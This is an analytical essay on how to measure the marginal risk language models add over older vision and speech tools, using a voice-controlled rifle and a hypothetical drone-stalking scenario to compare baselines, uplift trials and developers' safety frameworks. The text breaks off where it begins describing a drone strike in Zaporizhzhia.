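# Measuring the marginal risk of language models when older tools already suffice

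## What marginal risk means, and the case of a voice-controlled rifle

Marginal risk is the risk that a new technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. The term comes up most often in debates about how freely developers should release language models, which are general models that read and write text and code and often handle images and speech. Marginal risk is fairly easy to assess when a model offers something that nothing else does, and harder when older tools already suffice for the harm in question, or nearly do. Software that detects faces or transcribes spoken orders was common before language models were, and a capable engineer could have used it to build a machine that aims on command or a drone that follows a chosen person. If someone now builds such a machine with a language model inside, it is clearly dangerous, but it is hard to tell how much of the danger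 to attribute to the model.

### The rifle and the ban

Around the start of 2025, a video of a home-made robotic rifle spread across social media. An engineer who posts as STS 3D had put the rifle on a motorised mount about the size of a washing machine and linked it to OpenAI's Realtime API, which developers use to build programs that talk with users. In the video he tells the system that "we're under attack from the front left and front right" and asks it to respond accordingly. The rifle swings and fires to both sides, and a cheerful synthetic voice offers further help. Tangermann reported in *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* that the shots appeared to be blanks, and ZME Science also described a garage project firing blanks.

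OpenAI cut off his access. A spokesperson said that the company had "proactively identified this violation of our policies" before any reporter asked, according to Tangermann's follow-up, *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*. Under those policies, customers may not make or operate weapons with the help of OpenAI's products, and they may not hand over to them the running of some kinds of system that could endanger people. A year earlier the company had dropped a broader ban on military uses but kept the rule about weapons. Slashdot relayed the news on 9 January 2025. Whether closing one account prevents much harm depends partly on what else the engineer could have connected to the rifle.

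The order in which he built things matters more than the ban for measuring what the model added. The videos listed alongside STS 3D's *Here's a quick update on Sentradel, the new company I’m starting* include several stages of the build, a control panel on an ordinary computer screen, and a simulation of aiming and firing with a laser. None of their titles refers to a language model. The list has no dates, so it cannot prove that all of these clips came first. But the engineer captioned the viral clip as a "project integration" of OpenAI's service, which sounds like a connection to something that already existed, and Toole wrote in *ChatGPT Shuts Down Viral Voice-Activated Sentry Gun Powered By Its A.I* that the engineer had been chronicling the build on TikTok. He most likely had a mount that could turn and aim, with a working control panel, before he added the voice interface.

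### Two readings of the same video

On one reading, the language model contributed only a spoken interface, which older speech software could have provided. In 2018, for example, the artist Alexander Reben got a Google smart speaker to fire a pellet gun at an apple. Reben said the project took about 30 minutes, apart from reprogramming the voice commands, and that an Amazon Echo or a cellphone would have produced the same outcome, according to a Washington Post story carried by NDTV. Google protested that the device did not use "any type of AI". Engadget's *Google Assistant fired a gun* (2018) says the gun went off barely a second after the command.

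Reben's gun is only a partial precedent, though. His speaker recognized one fixed phrase and triggered one fixed action, and the gun did not aim. STS 3D's order named two directions and left the response to the machine. A programmer could get a similar result from older software by listing the phrases in advance and tying each one to a movement. This would be tedious but straightforward, and the list would not cover orders the programmer had not anticipated.

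The second reading holds that the model mattered because it made flexible commands easy for anyone to add. Tangermann called OpenAI's service "an easy way" to let a weapon make sense of verbal commands. The US military seems willing to pay a lot for plain-language control. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would let one person without special training direct a group of drones or robot boats by text or voice, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). One sample order tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line, the kind of condition that a fixed list of phrases handles badly.

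The contest is evidence of what a rich buyer hopes for, but it doesn't measure what untrained people can do. It also concerns people who command machines that somebody else has built. The rifle's audience had no such machine, and nothing in the video suggests that a language model would have given them one. So the two readings may each be right about different people. The model probably added little beyond a voice for STS 3D, who could already build and steer the mount. Someone who took over his finished machine might have gained more, since they could speak to it without learning his control panel. A viewer with neither the mount nor the skill to make it would have gained nothing from a voice interface alone.

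### The basic terms

Arguments about cases like this one go wrong quickly when people use the same words for different things, so the terms need fixing.

*Marginal risk* is always relative to a stated set of other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a formal framework for assessing it. The paper defines the marginal risk of openly released models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or earlier technologies such as web search. For the rifle, marginal risk is the danger that remains after subtracting what STS 3D, or anyone else, could have done with a motorised mount and ordinary speech software.

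Marginal risk is measured against a *baseline*, meaning the tools, information and help that people are assumed to have without the model under study. For the rifle, a sensible baseline is an engineer with a working mount, an internet connection and a speech recogniser, but no language model. Other baselines would give different answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. That would be awkward here because speech recognition is a form of AI, and excluding it would credit the language model with work that a smart speaker could do in 2018.

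*Older tools* are vision and speech programs made for one task, whether engineers designed them by hand or trained a small neural network. An example is the program that the smart speaker uses to pick out a command. *Integration* is the work of choosing separate components and connecting them so that they work together. On the rifle, it meant turning a spoken sentence into a movement of the mount, and Tangermann noted that it was unclear exactly how the engineer had done this. A language model could in principle help with integration by writing the connecting software and by interpreting orders while the machine runs, but the video is evidence only of the interpreting.

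*Uplift* is the measured difference in performance between people who have the model and comparable people who do not. One AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), proposes controlled trials of the two groups to find "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. The paper fairly criticizes the framework for never giving a number for "material". To measure uplift for the rifle, a researcher might replace the weapon with a harmless pointer, give one group a language model and another group older speech software, and count how many people in each group get the pointer to obey spoken directions. In an invented example, if 14 of 20 people succeeded with the model and 11 of 20 without it, the uplift would be 15 percentage points, though with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. The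 viral video has no comparison group. It is an *existence proof*, which shows that something can be done but not how many people could do it.

People most often confuse the last two terms. A *skill barrier* is the knowledge a task demands, without which a person fails however long they try. Someone who cannot program might spend a year on the rifle's connecting software and still have a mount that doesn't respond to commands. *Convenience* is time, money or effort saved by people who would have succeeded anyway. If the Realtime API saved STS 3D a few evenings of writing out phrases, he gained convenience, but it didn't remove a skill barrier because he didn't face one.

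Convenience can still increase harm, since people who save time may use it to do more. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes a higher chance that an attack succeeds ("efficacy uplift") from a larger number of attacks ("volume uplift") and the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims ("target uplift"). A lower skill barrier should mainly increase efficacy, for people who used to fail, while saved time is more likely to increase volume. A hobbyist with one rifle mount in a garage has little use for volume, but an organisation that builds machines by the hundred might benefit from it.

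### What each kind of software does

A vision detector takes in a picture, typically one frame of video, and lists the objects it finds, with a position and a confidence score for each. It covers only the categories in its training data, so a detector for drones cannot detect boats. In exchange, it is fast enough to keep up with a moving object, and a small one can process tens of frames a second on modest hardware. Fortune (2025) described a turret called the Bullfrog that uses computer vision to identify and aim at enemy drones, while a person presses the button to fire. The turrets from STS 3D's next venture, his company Sentradel, also find and track small drones by machine vision, along with sound, according to dev.ua's *American startup Sentradel showed autonomous turrets for destroying FPV drones*, which describes no language model in them. The rifle in the viral video needed no vision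 because the engineer supplied the directions himself and it fired at nearby walls.

A speech recogniser converts sound into either a transcript or a match with one of a set of stored phrases. It works about as fast as a person talks, with a delay of perhaps a second at the end. It does not interpret the words. The words "front left" in a transcript have no effect on a motor until a programmer links them to it, and if the speaker says "over by the door" instead, a system built on stored phrases does nothing or does the wrong thing.

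A language model accepts a much wider range of input, including text, the developer's instructions about the form of the answer and, in many current models, speech and images. It generates its output piece by piece, and that output can be a reply, code or a command in a format that another machine can read. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes the model on the rifle producing commands of this kind, interpreting the spoken order and returning directions that the device could follow. An answer may take a fraction of a second or several seconds, longer if the model reasons first, and the same request can produce different answers each time. The model is therefore better suited to passing on an order than to following a moving object many times a second. OpenAI's planned part in the Pentagon contest was also limited to passing on orders. Unnamed people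 told Bloomberg for *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) that its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, with no role in flying the drones or in targeting.

### Total risk and marginal risk

A small role for the model does not make the machine any safer to stand in front of. Total risk is all the harm to expect from some kind of misuse, whatever tools people use for it. If R₁ is the expected harm in a year when the model is available, and R₀ is the expected harm in the same year with only the baseline tools, then

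marginal risk = R₁ − R₀

and the total is R₁. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that voice-controlled weapons would injure 100 people a year if their makers had only older tools, and 103 if they also had the model. The total risk is 103 injuries and the marginal risk is 3. Someone who quotes the first number as the danger of the model is overstating it about thirtyfold. Someone who quotes the second as the danger of the weapons is making the opposite mistake, and arguably a worse one.

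Real figures usually describe totals. For example, *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that drones killed 1,000 civilians in Sudan in the first half of 2026. That figure counts deaths from drones however people obtained and steered them, so it cannot by itself show what a language model contributed, if anything.

Marginal risk isn't necessarily small just because older tools exist. Kapoor and colleagues compared two kinds of misuse that both had long histories before open models arrived. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. That was in early 2024, and such judgements have to be made afresh as models improve. They judged the added risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. People had used Photoshop for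 this for years, and one bot running on earlier techniques had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women, but open image models made it much easier for people without expertise to produce pictures of a specific person. The two cases differed in how many people could use the older tools and how well society could defend itself.

A model with a low marginal risk can still be unsafe. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, used the concept of marginal risk in its 2024 report on open models to avoid holding them to stricter rules than systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it warned that distributing an unsafe model is not wise merely because equally unsafe ones already exist. Gizmodo observed that plenty of open-source models could have replaced OpenAI's on the rifle. If so, OpenAI's model added very little risk, but a voice-controlled rifle is still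 dangerous, and the low marginal risk does not weaken the case for managing that danger.

The video doesn't settle any of this, because the only person in it is a skilled engineer who probably already had a mount that could aim. His case is mostly evidence about convenience. Measuring marginal risk requires studying people who would have failed with the older tools and finding out which of them can now succeed.

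## Choosing what to compare the model with

Researchers have to decide what "without a language model" means before they can look for people who would have failed without one. Someone who lacks the newest model may still have last year's, a camera that tracks faces, or only a printed manual. The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on which alternative researchers assume, so they should write down the whole question, including that alternative, before they measure anything.

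### Writing the question down

A usable question specifies the actor and what they can already do, the harm they intend, the setting, the time and money they have, and what they would use if the model did not exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses similar scenarios for cyberattacks, each with an actor, a target and a method, such as a group that breaks into a small company's systems and extorts it with ransomware. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* draws on past frequencies, case histories and expert judgement to estimate the risk before AI adds to it.

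Suppose an adult who has never programmed, acting alone, wants a drone to follow a particular neighbour around a public park for ten minutes without the neighbour's consent. They have a month of evenings and roughly the price of a good phone to spend. How much more likely are they to succeed with the new model than with the baseline? This is a better question than whether a language model could help a stalker use a drone, because the answer to that is almost certainly yes and nobody can act on it.

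Changing any of these terms can change the answer. A professional programmer needs less help, so the model adds less. On a crowded street, nearly everyone might fail with or without the model, and the measured difference would shrink towards zero even if the model were very useful in the park.

Even the better question doesn't specify whether the machine must recognise the neighbour or only follow them. A drone with an ordinary follow mode keeps in view whoever the operator selects on a screen, so the operator does the recognising. A machine that picks out the neighbour unaided is harder to build. The question should therefore state whether the operator may point out the neighbour at the start. We assume below that they may.

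### The six steps of Kapoor and colleagues

Kapoor and colleagues turned this kind of preparation into a six-step checklist. They adapted it from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. They wrote it for openly released models, but the steps also work for any other model.

Threat identification comes first. The analyst names the misuse and describes how it would be carried out, by whom, and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state agency would go about it differently. The question about the park includes most of these details for the drone.

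Next the analyst describes the existing risk, which is how much of the harm already happens without the model. For the drone, this would mean finding out how often people already stalk others with drones, whether flown by hand or in a follow mode. The third step covers existing defences, such as the spam filters and criminal law that Kapoor and colleagues mention. Defences against the drone include stalking laws, flight rules and noise, since small drones are loud and most people look up when they hear one.

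The model enters the analysis only at the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats biological facts anyone can read on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. If it writes phishing emails, the filters that catch human-written ones may catch these too. A model adds risk where it allows something that older tools did not, or where it produces more harmful material than existing defences can handle. For the drone, the evidence would be a difference in how many people succeed.

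In the fifth step, ease of defending against new risk, the analyst considers how defenders will respond, perhaps with the help of the same models. Defending against physical harms is probably harder than defending against digital ones. An email provider can update a filter for millions of users overnight, but there is no comparable way to protect people walking in a park. In the last step, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, including any forecast of how capable or cheap models will become. In the drone case, one large assumption is that an untrained person would keep working on the project for a month.

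Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their checklist. It does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, or account for the downsides of withholding it. It covers only misuses that someone has already thought of. Completing it can show that several companies need to act together, but does not compel them to. A completed checklist is therefore one input to a decision about release.

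### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then took seven kinds of misuse commonly associated with open models and checked one earlier study of each against the six steps.

| Kind of misuse | Steps the study skipped | Steps it covered only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing scams | Existing defences, marginal risk, uncertainty | Existing risk, ease of defence |
| Cyberattacks | Existing risk, marginal risk, uncertainty | Threat, existing defences, ease of defence |
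| Disinformation | Existing defences, marginal risk | Existing risk, ease of defence |
| Biological weapons | Existing risk, marginal risk, ease of defence, uncertainty | Existing defences |
| Voice-cloning scams | None | Existing risk, existing defences, marginal risk, ease of defence |
| Faked sexual images of adults | Existing defences, uncertainty | Existing risk, marginal risk, ease of defence |
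| Generated child sexual abuse material | None | None |

All seven studies at least partly described the threat, but four gave no evidence of marginal risk. The biological study, for instance, clearly explained how untrained people might obtain a pandemic pathogen but did not compare the model's help with what they could find on the internet.

The one complete analysis, of generated child sexual abuse material, shows what the steps require in practice. The researchers started from the finding that photorealistic generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They described the existing laws and the matching systems that platforms already used. Then they traced most of the generated images to one family of openly released models and explained why watermarks would be hard to enforce on models that anyone can alter.

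The survey is limited evidence because it covers only one study for each kind of misuse, which can't show how a whole literature performs. Kapoor and colleagues also note that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, and that they did not require the studies to compare open models with anything. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still found that most evaluations fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and proprietary models.

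None of the seven kinds involves a machine that detects a person with a camera and acts on the detection. Biological weapons do physical harm but need no camera, and voice cloning relies on speech software but is used for fraud rather than physical harm. The companies' own safety policies don't fill the gap either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the evidence on AI risks, notes that these policies focus on a few kinds of catastrophe and give less emphasis to others, such as unlawful surveillance. Anyone assessing the drone therefore has to gather the evidence for almost every step from scratch.

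### Five baselines for one drone

Suppose a developer is about to release a new language model. With that model and everything else now available, 40 of 100 untrained people would get the drone to follow the neighbour. The table gives five possible baselines. All the numbers, including the 40, are invented. The baseline with older tools also includes web search, and the two baselines with language models include both web search and the older tools.

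| What people have instead of the new model | Successes per 100 people | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No digital help | 1 | 39 |
| Web search and tutorials | 8 | 32 |
| Older vision and speech tools | 30 | 10 |
| The best existing hosted model | 36 | 4 |
| The best existing open-weight model | 38 | 2 |

If the baseline is no digital help, the would-be stalker has to learn to fly the drone by hand from a printed manual. Nobody is in this position, so the comparison attributes to the new model everything that the internet and the drone's own tracking software already provide. The figure of 39 is therefore close to the total risk rather than the risk the model adds.

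According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of how much models help people with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks typically compare a model's output with the results of an internet search. That makes sense where the main obstacle is a lack of information. It fits the drone case less well, because people mostly learn from a good tutorial which existing software to use. A baseline that lets them read about a tracker but not run one is artificial.

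Allowing older vision and speech tools causes the largest fall in the table, from 32 to 10, because a ready-made follow mode would handle most of the task. The remaining ten are people who needed the model's help to choose a suitable tool or get it working. How much older tools achieve has to be measured, and the true figure could be well above or below 30. This baseline resembles what *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, calls a "pre-AI" baseline, for example one limited to the technology of 2023, although the older tools are also AI.

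Comparing the new model with the best hosted model, which people use through an account on a company's servers, measures what one more language model adds rather than what language models add in general. It also mixes ability with safeguards. If the hosted model refuses to help with stalking and the new one doesn't, more people could succeed with the new one even if it is no more capable. The company can also close a user's account, as OpenAI did with the rifle's builder.

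*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a new model and a rival's are equally capable, the new one is redundant only if people who intend harm know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using the two together. Williams and colleagues find the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The drone case supports these doubts. An untrained person will probably use whichever chatbot is already on their phone, so the existence of a more helpful one elsewhere is not very reassuring.

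The best open-weight model is a demanding baseline because no company can withdraw it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones. In the table, the open-weight model produces slightly more successes than the hosted model because it is assumed to be a little less capable but to refuse fewer people. If the hosted model rarely refused such requests, it might well produce more successes than the open-weight one.

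Changing the comparison has reduced the measured increase from 39 to 2, although the new model is the same. Percentages can add to the confusion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the drone table, going from 38 successes to 40 is also a rise of about 5%, while going from 1 to 40 is a fortyfold increase. Neither figure measures how many more people can now stalk a neighbour.

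The right baseline depends on the decision. A legislator who wants to know whether language models in general have made this kind of stalking easier should compare them with the older tools. A developer deciding whether to release another model also needs to compare it with existing models, but should publish the comparison with older tools as well. A baseline of recent models rises with every release, so using it alone can hide how much risk language models have added in total.

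### Choosing the baseline to suit the answer

Critics object that a company can pick whichever baseline makes its model look safest. The published policies leave room for this. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools, "such as internet search". Microsoft included open-weight models among the tools already available. Meta set its most serious threshold at a threat that "would not occur without this particular model".

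These companies were thinking of catastrophes rather than stalkers, but the drone example shows how much their tests differ. Compared with internet search alone, the new model adds 32 successes. By Meta's standard, it might add none that count, because some people could already have succeeded another way.

Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would do so only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, and that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Refusing to help a stalker may protect nobody if a rival's model gives the same help. But a company can seldom see all of a rival's safeguards, and it has a commercial reason to underrate them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked Google DeepMind down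 for a similar provision.

It is better to choose the baselines before testing and to report more than one. Many argue that disclosing the baseline solves most of the problem, and the workshop paper on pre-AI and post-AI baselines asks developers to state which kind they use. Disclosure would help, but a developer could still disclose a baseline that makes the model's marginal risk look small. Choosing several baselines in advance would also make it harder for critics to overstate the risk by comparing every model with a world that has no internet.

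Defenders of the approach also argue that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues, despite their doubts about using rivals as a baseline, call the approach generally sensible and say absolute risk is harder to measure because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The true outcomes of both are often unknown or slow to appear, so they propose assessing the new system relative to the old one. Similarly, counting every case of drone stalking in a country would be very hard, but comparing two groups of volunteers who try to make a drone follow a consenting colleague is feasible.

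Experts seem to have become a little more guarded about relying on marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" on judging the risks of openness by marginal risk. The 2026 edition presents this as one approach, calls it complex in practice, and warns that small increases in risk can add up.

### "Already possible", but for whom?

A second complaint is that people who call a harm "already possible" often mean that an expert could do it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 of 100 robotics engineers could use older tools to make the drone follow the neighbour, and 97 could do it with the new model. The model adds 2 successes among the engineers and 10 among the untrained. A company that tests only engineers could truthfully report that its model makes almost no difference, but readers couldn't tell from the report whether many more people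 can now do it.

Evaluators should specify the actor's skill level and compare the model with older tools separately for each relevant group. Experts' results are still useful, since a few capable people may do a large share of the harm, but evaluators should not assume that other groups' results would be the same.

A fair answer to this complaint is that people can often buy what they lack the skill to build. Most people could not write tracking software, but they can buy a drone that already contains it. An honest baseline for an untrained person therefore includes finished products and help from acquaintances, as well as the separate components an engineer would start from. Simple following may be "already possible" for nearly anyone with enough money. But there might be no drone on sale that finds the neighbour by itself, and then this would be "already possible" only for people who can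 integrate the components.

### Who has to prove what

The hardest dispute is over what to do while the evidence is poor. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the studies they examined were not enough to demonstrate an increased risk. They advised policymakers to consider further measures if research reduces the uncertainty and shows that the marginal risk is significant, and to impose heavy compliance burdens on open developers only with sufficient justification. On this view, those who want restrictions have to show that the model adds risk beyond that of existing tools, because restrictions have drawbacks too, and without such a rule a regulator could restrict almost any general tool by imagining a misuse.

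Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that industries used talk of "evidence-based policy" to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. They want regulation to aim first at producing more evidence, and they list 15 regulatory goals for doing so. This addresses a weakness in the opposing view, because someone has to produce the evidence of marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that few evaluations use representative numbers of human participants, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

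Krueger is much blunter in an undated blog post, *marginal risk is bs*. He imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and thinks the existence of a second, equally careless laboratory would obviously not make its conduct acceptable. He also estimates that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be only three to ten times lower than the total.

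A commenter showed that the arithmetic can give a very different result. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and the first one built has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. A third raises it by only 2.88 percentage points, to 89.28%. Krueger accepted the correction, but the example arguably supports his broader argument, since each developer could cite a small marginal risk while the total risk was near 90%.

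His objection is stronger against a baseline of other people's equally reckless behaviour than against a baseline of older tools. Cameras and follow modes exist for many harmless reasons, so a developer who subtracts their effect isn't using someone else's recklessness as an excuse.

A marginal comparison can also reverse the burden of proof and place it on the new system. Williams and colleagues mention one such principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials as GAMAB, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

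Who bears the burden of proof matters most when a trial's result is ambiguous, as many will be. In the invented trial described earlier, 14 of 20 people succeeded with a model and 11 of 20 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the model's effect on the success rate runs from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 45. A regulator who requires proof of added risk would allow the model's release, while one who requires proof of no added risk would block it. The sensible standard probably depends on the size of the harm. If someone uses a drone to follow a person, the victim suffers badly, but the police and the manufacturer can respond before many others are harmed, so releasing the model before a larger trial is finished may be tolerable. If the risk is a pandemic, doing so could be disastrous. In either case, the developer should pay much of the cost of the trial, since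 nobody else has the model to test before release.

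## Establishing what older vision and speech tools already do

In the invented comparison of five baselines, 30 of 100 untrained people used older tools to make a drone follow a neighbour. The result depended mostly on that number, which reduced the new model's contribution from 32 successes to 10. Only a trial can establish the real figure, but a researcher can make a better estimate beforehand by listing what older tools have done, who got them to do it, and what it cost.

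### What goes into the inventory

Older software performs some functions of a machine that responds to people much better than others, so each function needs its own entry. Detecting a person means finding that somebody is in the picture. Recognising a face means working out whose it is, usually by comparing it with stored photographs. Following means keeping the same person in view as they move. Transcribing means turning a spoken command into text, and steering means moving the machine to its destination without hitting anything. The drone in the park doesn't need face recognition or speech, since its operator may point out the neighbour at the start.

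For each function, the researcher records performance, cost, build time, the skill needed, reliability outside a demonstration, and how many people have done it. Builders tend to leave abandoned versions and years of learning out of their reported build times. Skill should mean what the builder could already do when they started. The count of people should separate those who built a tool from those who bought it finished, because the two groups faced very different obstacles. Every entry needs a date, since prices fall and a company that rents out a recognition service can withdraw it.

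Where nobody has published a figure, the researcher should write "unknown". Most accounts of home-made machines include no success rate, and it is tempting to fill the gap with an impression from a video.

Listing functions separately can also make a complete machine look easier to build than it is. If five functions each work 90% of the time and fail independently, all five work on only about 59% of attempts (0.9⁵), even if the connections between them are perfect. The inventory should therefore include examples of complete machines as well as their parts.

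### A $200 drone that looked for friends

One of the better-documented early examples is a drone that Lukas Biewald, an American machine learning entrepreneur, built for a column on cheap hardware. He describes it in O'Reilly's *How to build an autonomous, voice-controlled, face-recognizing drone for $200*. Biewald (2017) linked to that article in *The Voice-Controlled, Face Recognizing, Drone Journey* on 28 February 2017, so it appeared more than five years before ChatGPT.

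He bought a small ready-made drone, ran the control program on his laptop, and used Microsoft's paid online services for face and speech recognition. The drone cost $200 new, or $130 or less second-hand. Microsoft charged $1.50 per 1,000 pictures for face recognition and $4 per 1,000 requests for speech transcription. At one picture a second, face recognition for a ten-minute flight would have cost 90 cents, which is close to free for a hobbyist.

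The $200 in the title is still a little low. It leaves out the laptop, the two spare batteries he recommended, and a protective shell that he glued back together many times before it fell apart and needed replacing. He had also tried building a drone from parts, which cost far more than buying one and "never flew quite right".

The service took about 200 milliseconds to return a result for each face. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers roughly 30 centimetres in that time, which hardly matters to a drone hovering in one place. The delay would matter more to a drone chasing a runner, but his only took off, turned on the spot and looked for people whose photographs he had supplied. During testing he crashed it into walls, furniture, house plants and guests, and he put off more sophisticated searching until he had more space.

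The drone recognised faces and took spoken commands, but it steered poorly and didn't follow people. Its builder thought the recognition worked much better than he had expected, given the wide-angle camera and loud propellers, but he did not publish how often it identified the right person. His later O'Reilly article, *Build a talking, face-recognizing doorbell for about $100*, has the same limitation. He found a rival service from Amazon mostly excellent at recognising his friends, but a few friends at a front door are an easy test.

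The account is more useful on integration. He wrote that the hardest part of the speech control was getting sound from a web page to the service in the right format, which took up most of the code. The recognition itself was "extremely easy to use". Anyone who recorded only the price and quality of the rented services would miss the work most likely to stop a beginner.

He had a master's degree in computer science from Stanford, had founded a company that prepared data for training machine-learning systems, had programmed robots seriously, and had already built one that classified images. The entry under "skill needed" for this drone should therefore read "professional programmer with some robotics experience", though his success doesn't show how much less skill would have been enough.

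At least one other person, the Microsoft employee Mark Torr, repeated the project and improved on it. He wrote a guide in ten numbered parts, which Biewald called much easier to follow than his own article. When a member of the hobbyist forum DIY Drones reposted the article, one reader complained that the code did not seem to be available, but that reader had already connected speech control to a similar drone. Amazon's *How to build a portable voice controlled drone for under $500* describes a drone built by a technology demonstrator at the company Mobiquity, who mentioned that a number of guides already existed. Speech control was thus well within reach of hobbyists who could program. None of these accounts indicates how many readers tried and gave up.

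Getting a drone to steer itself took more teaching. PyData's *Building a (semi) Autonomous Drone with Python*, a 2016 conference talk for programmers, presented drones as cheap enough to count as toys and showed how to make one move by itself. Making a drone hold its position reliably is harder. *PiDrone*, by Brand, Roy and colleagues, describes a college robotics course in which students work through a series of projects before their drones can use a camera and distance sensors to stay in place. Students who complete such a course overcome a skill barrier with the help of teachers and a tested design, so their experience is a fairer guide to what beginners need than the success of an experienced programmer.

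By November 2021, Microsoft was teaching programmers to go further than Biewald had. Microsoft Reactor's *Drones, face detection, and Azure IOT* (2021) was an hour-long online session. Microsoft Reactor also ran a 90-minute workshop in London on the same subject, and told developers in the notice for it, *Let's code a drone to detect objects*, that following a face would take about 20 more lines of code. A short program isn't necessarily easy to write, though. This one relied on a detector and flight controls that other people had already written, and the workshop was for developers, with an instructor in the room.

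### The drone that chased people

On 2 March 2024, Luis Wenus, an engineer and entrepreneur, posted a video of a small commercial drone that chased people. He had started the project "as a game". He and another engineer, Robert Lukoszko, used an object detector to find people and made the drone fly towards them at full speed. They added face recognition that worked at up to 10 metres, according to Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours*. The drone was unarmed. Wenus wanted to warn that crowds in public places had no protection against an armed version, and he said he would not publish the code.

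The "few hours" in the headline is Wenus's own figure. It may well be right, but it doesn't include the time the two men had spent becoming engineers, and someone issuing a warning has a reason to stress how easy the system was to build. Live Science gives the range of the face recognition but not how often it identified the right person, and it doesn't describe the test conditions or any failed attempts. Wenus said that building such a system takes technical knowledge, but he expected the software to become easier to write, partly because of AI coding assistants.

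The drone's build time may not show what engineers can do with older tools alone. The detector that found people was an older tool, but by 2024 many engineers were using language models to write code, and Live Science does not report whether the two who built the drone did. If they did, their build time cannot serve as a baseline for work without a language model. Entries from before late 2022 are less likely to have this problem, although the tools in them are worse. A researcher who needs a current baseline without language models has to find out how each recent builder wrote the software, or run a new test in which nobody has a model.

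### Drones that follow people out of the box

An untrained person can skip nearly all of this work by buying a drone that already follows people. In a 2020 workshop paper, *Defending Against Consumer Drone Privacy Attacks*, Watkins, Sartalamacchia and colleagues studied the tracking mode on two drones from DJI, which they said controlled 74% of the world's commercial drone market. The user selects a person in the camera's picture, and the drone follows and films them from the front, from behind or while circling, adjusting to their speed as they walk, drive or swim. DJI built this mode from its own algorithm, a general object detector and an existing tracking program, all of which are older tools in the sense used here.

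Their motivating example is close to the drone in the park. Whenever a family's teenage daughters have friends over to swim, a neighbour's drone flies itself back and forth just above the garden fence and films them. Watkins and colleagues place such drones at the first level above fully manual control, since the user sets the task and the drone works out how to move.

They also tested the mode with each of the two drones by having a person walk around while watching the drone's picture on a phone. The person confirmed that the drone was keeping up. This is decent evidence that the function worked without any programming by the user. It is weaker evidence that the drone could follow a neighbour who doesn't cooperate, walks under trees or joins a crowd. The drone also doesn't identify anyone, so if it loses the neighbour, the operator may have to find and select them again.

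Consumer tracking changes the inventory more than any home-made machine does. Because DJI's engineers have already solved the hard part, an operator who has pointed out a person to follow only needs to know how to use a phone app, not how to program.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The most serious evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone, citing Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it.

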